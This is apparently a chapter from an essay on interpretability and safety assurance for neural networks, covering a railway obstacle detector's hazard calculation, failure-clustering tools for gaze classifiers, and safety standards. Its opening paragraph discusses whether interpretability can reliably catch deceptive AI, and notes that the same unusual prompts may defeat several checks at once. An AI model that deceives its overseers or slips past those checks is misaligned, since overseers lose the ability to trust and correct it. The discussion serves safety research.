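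Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that interpretability methods will become reliable enough to rule out deception. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he recommends them as one safeguard among several, since testing a model's behaviour isn't fully reliable either. His recommendation fits the evidence from the graphs better than full reliance or dismissal. A method that misses some problems is still useful alongside safeguards that miss different ones, but less so if the same unusual prompts defeat them all.

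In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that large models are complex systems, which people should not expect to reduce to mechanisms simple enough to understand. They favour studying broader patterns in a model's activity. Many prompts still lack a satisfying explanation, which supports their doubts, and Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply. But the bracket circuit led to a failure that anyone can reproduce by giving the model a longer list, so a small mechanism can be worth finding even if most of the model stays unexplained.

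## A railway obstacle detector, and what a safety case can use

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. An attribution graph or a proof about ACAS Xu could be part of that evidence, but the engineers also have to show how often the whole system will fail. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues at the University of Bremen worked through such an argument for driverless freight trains in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), from the layers of a neural network up to a failure rate per hour.

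### Six channels that must all fail

The trains would run on ordinary open lines with no staff on board. Signalling keeps other trains away, so the detector only has to find unexpected obstacles, such as people, fallen trees or cars on a level crossing. Peleska and colleagues use machine learning only for perception. A conventional program, which existing railway standards can cover, calculates stopping distances and applies the brakes.

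Each detection module has two channels with separate cameras, processors and power supplies. One channel uses conventional image processing and the other a neural network. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. The system has three modules, and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track. Unless a voter or the wiring fails, the system therefore misses an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

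The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. Peleska and colleagues take 10⁻⁷ per hour as the tolerable rate, or once in about 1,100 years of continuous running. They adopt this figure from earlier research, reasoning that a freight train endangers fewer people than a passenger train. They make an exception for dangerous goods, which would still need a driver on board. They also limit the speed to 120 km/h because they found no reliable published failure rates for camera-based detection on faster trains.

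### Dividing images into classes

The researchers cannot test every possible image, so they divide the images into classes and test some from each. A network may group images differently from people, who would sort obstacles into cars, trees and so on. The researchers therefore derive the classes from the network's layers, which makes this an internal method.

Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without changing the network's output on the way. Take an image with only two pixels, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and a network that computes

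ReLU(0.5 − |x − y|),

where an output of 0 means "obstacle". The network then reports an obstacle whenever the pixels differ by at least 0.5. The images (1, 0) and (0, 1) both get this answer. But any gradual change from one to the other passes through an image with two equal pixels, where the output is 0.5 and the answer is "no obstacle". The two images therefore belong to different classes, while (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.2) belong to the same one.

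A program can explore the classes of a real image network, although nobody can draw them. Each layer is a function whose slope is known almost everywhere. The program combines the slopes at a given image to find directions in which the pixels can change without affecting the output, then follows those directions to other images in the class. The idea comes from Benfenati and Marta, who replaced functions such as ReLU with smooth approximations. Peleska and colleagues simplified the mathematics so that it works with ReLU itself. For the conventional channel, a class is the set of images that take the same path through that channel's code.

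The reconstruction shows which images the network treats alike, but it doesn't give a rule that a person could read. It also doesn't show what is in the images. The network's output is the same for every image in a class, but some of those images might show a car and others only a shadow. The researchers therefore also use information supplied by people to separate classes by content, for example images of a car that the network recognises and images of a car that it fails to detect.

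Peleska and colleagues tried the method on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. In 2023 there was no public collection of images of obstacles on railway tracks.

### Estimating the errors that remain

The classes found so far may not be all of them. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, address this with the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to get every item in a set. If class i turns up with probability p_i, the expected number of draws is

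E = ∫₀^∞ (1 − ∏(1 − e^(−p_i·x))) dx.

For four equally common classes, this gives about 8.3 draws. The test then has three steps:

1. Draw images of obstacles at random until every known class has appeared. Repeat this many times to estimate how common each class is and how many draws are usually enough.
2. Suppose that there is one more class, u, made up of obstacles that the network overlooks, and that it turns up with probability p_u. Work out how many draws would almost certainly include it.
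3. Draw that many images. If none belongs to such a class, conclude with the chosen confidence that no overlooked class is as common as p_u.

If p_u is one in 1,000, adding u to the four classes raises the expected number of draws from 8.3 to about 1,000. To be cautious, Peleska and colleagues add p_u to the rate of errors already found.

Gleirscher and colleagues recommend this test because counting errors in a random sample takes too many images when errors are rare. But their test needs about as many, since by the zero-disagreement bound, ruling out u at 95% confidence takes about 3/p_u images, whatever the other classes are. The classes can help an analyst show that the tests have reached every known part of the network's behaviour, but they don't make an unknown part easier to find.

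### From miss rates to a hazard rate

Suppose each channel misses 4% of obstacles and the channels fail independently. Both channels in a module then miss 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%, of obstacles. The researchers calculated this with a Markov model, which represents the module as a set of states with a given rate of moving from one to another. The model included faults in the cameras, wiring and voter, but they were so rare that they hardly changed the result. The researchers also assumed that an obstacle or degraded camera data would occur twice a day. For three modules, the hazard rate is

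(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

The table applies the same formula to simpler designs.

| Design | Share of obstacles missed | Dangerous misses per hour | One miss in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4% | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 12 days |
| One module | 0.16% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 months |
| Two modules that must agree | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 540 years |
| Three modules that must agree | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 330,000 years |

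Three modules achieve a rate nearly 300 times lower than the tolerable rate. Peleska and colleagues conclude that engineers could already get such a detector certified, even if cameras are its only sensors.

The 4% is an assumption, because the statistical test meant to supply it had not been run on railway images. The researchers inferred from published studies that neither type of channel could yet get below 2%, and railway experts found the estimates in the model plausible.

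The exact figure matters little. If every channel missed 10% of obstacles, six independent channels would still give a rate of 8.3 × 10⁻⁸, just within the limit. The low rate comes almost entirely from multiplying the miss rates together, which is valid only if the channels fail independently.

Requiring all three modules to agree also has a practical drawback, because a single false alarm stops the train. The researchers hope eventually to accept a majority of two modules out of three. At a 4% miss rate, this would give about 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour, which is too many, so each channel would have to miss fewer than about 2.5% of obstacles.

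### Do the channels fail independently?

Suppose 1% of obstacles are invisible to every channel, perhaps because they are dark and low on the track, and each channel misses about 3% of the others. Each channel still misses 4% overall, so testing the channels separately would give the same results as before. But the whole system misses at least 1% of obstacles, which is one dangerous miss every 50 days, or more than 8,000 times the tolerable rate.

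More generally, if a share c of obstacles defeats all six channels, the hazard rate is at least c/12 per hour. To keep it below 10⁻⁷, c must be less than about one in 830,000. Testing this directly at 95% confidence would require 2.5 million independent scenes with obstacles, and at least one channel would have to detect the obstacle in every scene.

Peleska and colleagues identify bad weather as a common cause of failure. They expect the cameras to detect it, since fog produces a series of images without shapes and a sandstorm looks like random noise. The system would then report a fault and stop the train.

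To check for other common causes, they propose using a program to find the pixels in each test image that were essential to each channel's answer. A chi-squared test is then used to test whether the two sets of pixels are statistically related. If one channel recognises a car by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille, the researchers infer that the channels will make mistakes independently.

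This inference is weak, because channels that succeed for different reasons can still fail together. Darkness, for example, hides both the wheels and the grille. The test may also reject good designs. If a car is on the left of the image, both channels should rely on pixels there, so the pixels they use will be related even if their methods have nothing in common. Finding no relationship in a few thousand images also can't rule out a shared failure on one obstacle in 830,000.

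The railway standard EN 50129 is stricter about such arguments. According to Peleska and colleagues, it lets engineers take credit for duplicate channels only against random hardware faults. A gap in a network's training is a systematic fault, which recurs whenever the same conditions do. The researchers therefore use two newer standards that allow for failures caused by imperfect learning, ANSI/UL 4600 for autonomous products and ISO 21448 for road vehicles. The argument is admissible under these standards, but the channels may still not be independent.

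The calculation seems to allow the system only one chance to detect each obstacle, which probably makes the estimate too pessimistic. In the example settings, the network processes ten images per second. An obstacle that is invisible at 500 metres may be obvious at 300, although by then the train may not be able to stop.

### Do the test images represent the railway?

The statistical test assumes that images are drawn independently from a large database of obstacles on tracks, and its result applies only to that database. If the database has no images of fallen power cables, drawing more images will not show whether the network overlooks them.

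Peleska and colleagues argue that their description of the operating environment is complete because the signalling system only sends trains onto permitted tracks. This is a good argument about where trains can go, and one that car makers can't use. But it doesn't show which objects will turn up on those tracks, or how they will look at dusk through a dirty lens.

Retraining creates a further problem, because the engineers need new images to repeat the test. If too many images fall outside the known classes, Gleirscher and colleagues extend the training set, retrain the network, work out its classes again and repeat the test.

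### Grouping the failures by cause

The Bremen method estimates how often a network fails. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) presents HUDD, which is meant to help engineers find the conditions under which a network fails. The researchers developed it with IEE, which makes car sensors. One of IEE's systems uses networks to classify the direction of a driver's gaze from pictures of the eyes.

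A network with high average accuracy can still fail dangerously under particular conditions. IEE generated many of its eye images with a simulator that varied the angle of the head. Few of these images showed the head at extreme angles, where one eye is barely visible. A network could therefore do well in the test but fail whenever a driver turned their head far to one side.

HUDD works from the images that the network got wrong:

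1. For each image, calculate how much each neuron contributed to the wrong answer. This produces a heatmap, a table of relevance scores for the neurons in a layer.
2. Measure the distance between every two heatmaps.
3. Start with each image as its own cluster and keep merging the most similar clusters. Stop at the point where a larger number of clusters would no longer make them much more uniform.
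4. Show an engineer a few images from each cluster. The engineer decides what they have in common, such as a closed eye.

The relevance scores come from working backwards through the network. Each neuron's score is divided among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions to its activation. If a neuron has a relevance of 1 and its two inputs contributed 0.6 and 0.2, the inputs receive relevance scores of 0.75 and 0.25.

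Engineers can then decide on countermeasures, such as another type of sensor, or retrain the network. For retraining, HUDD searches a pool of unlabelled images for ones that resemble those in the clusters, so people have to label only those.

Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six networks. In each experiment, it sorted between 506 and 5,371 wrongly handled images into 11 to 20 clusters, few enough for a person to inspect. They report that it found all the distinct causes of error, and that retraining raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

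HUDD needs access to the network's neurons, which a company that buys a finished network may not have. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) presents SAFE, which works without that access. SAFE passes the wrongly handled images through a second network, which other researchers had trained on everyday photographs, and uses that network's activations to describe each image. It then reduces each description to fewer numbers and looks for dense groups of similar images. Attaoui and colleagues also used six networks and report improvements in accuracy of up to 35% after retraining. SAFE did better overall than HUDD and needed less time and memory.

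### Causes that clustering can miss

Both methods start from observed errors, so they form no cluster for a condition that is missing from the test set. Fahmy and colleagues note that under ISO/PAS 21448, an early version of ISO 21448, engineers remain liable for hazardous situations missing from the test set, even if the network meets its accuracy target.

A cause can also disappear during clustering. If a condition produces only five errors out of 5,000, those images may end up in a larger cluster with a different cause. Algorithms that look for dense groups, like SAFE's, often set isolated points aside as noise. Attaoui and colleagues point out a related weakness in HUDD. Only a few neurons in a layer may matter for an error, and thousands of tiny differences in the other neurons can outweigh the differences in those few.

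SAFE avoids this problem, but its second network groups images by visual similarity, whether or not the first network failed on them for the same reason. Two images of a turned head may be grouped together even though the first network failed on one because of a reflection and on the other because of a hidden eye. HUDD has the advantage that its heatmaps come from the network that made the mistake.

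An expert infers the cluster's name, as with the curve detectors. If all the images in a cluster show closed eyes in dim light, an engineer may name it "closed eye" when the light is causing the errors. The engineer can easily check this by using the simulator to generate pairs of images that differ only in how far the eyelid is open, and seeing whether the errors change with the eyelid's position.

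The claim that HUDD found every cause also needs care, because researchers can only count causes they know about. Attaoui and colleagues acknowledge that the true causes are usually unknown in practice. Analysts then have to judge clusters by measures such as compactness, but they can still give a compact cluster the wrong name.

### Human categories

Simulator settings such as head angle and eyelid position are categories that people chose. In the short 2024 position paper *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid argue that safety engineers rely too much on such categories. Standards increasingly call for a detailed description of the conditions in which an autonomous system will operate, such as road layouts, weather and other road users. Engineers use this description to choose training data and tests. But a network receives arrays of numbers, and the conditions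 in which it performs poorly may not match any item in the description. Ryan and McDermid expect this mismatch to produce false confidence and missed hazards. They think adding data and unusual test cases will close some gaps but will not remove the mismatch.

One of their examples is a network that identified street art on a building as a bus. Nobody would think to list "murals that resemble buses" as an operating condition. Their other example fits the argument less well. In 2018, an experimental Uber car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her, but the software kept changing its classification of her. A person with a bicycle is an ordinary human category, so people could have included it in a better list.

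Ryan and McDermid warn that a network doesn't necessarily struggle in the same conditions as people. This applies to the Bremen study's list of common causes, which consists of fog, snow and sandstorms, all hard for people to see through. But the study's classes come from the network rather than from human categories, which is close to what Ryan and McDermid recommend.

They propose that engineers start from a human description, then examine the trained network to find which conditions it can really handle, and compare the two. For each gap, the engineers would look for a safeguard elsewhere in the system, and would retrain the network only if the risk was severe and no safeguard worked better. They would also monitor the system in use for conditions outside the network's real limits.

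Ryan and McDermid report no experiments and are "unsure how feasible such an approach would be". They describe translating the network's internal distinctions into terms that a safety engineer can use as a substantial challenge. Earlier attempts suggest that they are right. The collision-avoidance rules became easier to understand only after researchers had reduced them to small boxes, and describing ten curve detectors took months. Engineers might have to start again after each retraining.

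### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, the standards that IEE has to follow, require engineers to identify situations in which a system might be unsafe and to design countermeasures. Clusters of failures can help engineers identify those situations. ANSI/UL 4600 requires an analysis of every hazard linked to autonomy but sets no numerical target. Peleska and colleagues, who apply this standard, say engineers should show that a network gets the right answers for the right reasons. They also use the classes to argue that their tests are thorough. In both cases, studying the network's interior supports the safety case, but the hazard rate has to come from testing and the assumption of independence.

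The general standard for functional safety, IEC 61508, offers less help. Ladkin (2024) writes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the standard's techniques don't cover software whose internal structure nobody can analyse, and that experts disagree about using statistics instead. In January 2024, ISO and IEC published guidance on this problem, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It contains no binding requirements, but Ladkin notes that courts may still treat such documents as describing good practice.

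TR 5469 divides an AI component into a model, which holds the learned information, and an algorithm, which uses the model and other inputs to reach a result such as a prediction. It suggests that engineers can often check the algorithm with existing methods because the algorithm contains little knowledge of the application. The model is then the harder part to check.

Ladkin objects that this division doesn't fit adaptive control, as in NASA's modified F-15. There the learning network was part of the controller and contained the knowledge of how to fly the aircraft, and a wrong command from it could cause harm directly. An engineer who treated the controller as an "algorithm" in the sense of TR 5469 would apply existing methods to the part that most needed new ones. Ladkin also objects that a controller produces commands, not predictions, but this point is weaker because the document mentions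 predictions only as an example.

### Accuracy and traceability

Ladkin suggests that a safety assessment could look for two properties in a learned model, accuracy and traceability. A model is accurate to the extent that its answers agree with the real world, and traceable to the extent that it can give, on request, a chain of reasoning that shows why its answers are correct or justified. For example, a network that examines medical scans might list the organs it has identified and the areas that look abnormal, so that a doctor could check each step.

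Ladkin thinks the safety analysis of a controller needs accuracy on every input within the controller's range of operating conditions. For a model that other software queries, the analyst has to find out which queries it will receive and whether it is accurate on them. He leaves open how to turn this into a measure of risk.

A proof about a limited region, like those for ACAS Xu, can establish accuracy there if experts have specified the right advisory. Fidelity can't establish accuracy, because it measures only how closely a reconstruction matches the network.

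Anyone can follow a path through a decision tree, but that may not make the network's decision traceable. An approximate tree may reach the network's answer by different steps, and the steps of an exact tree are hard to judge. Even exact and readable steps may not justify the answer. For example, a doctor can easily follow the asthma rule and still reject it.
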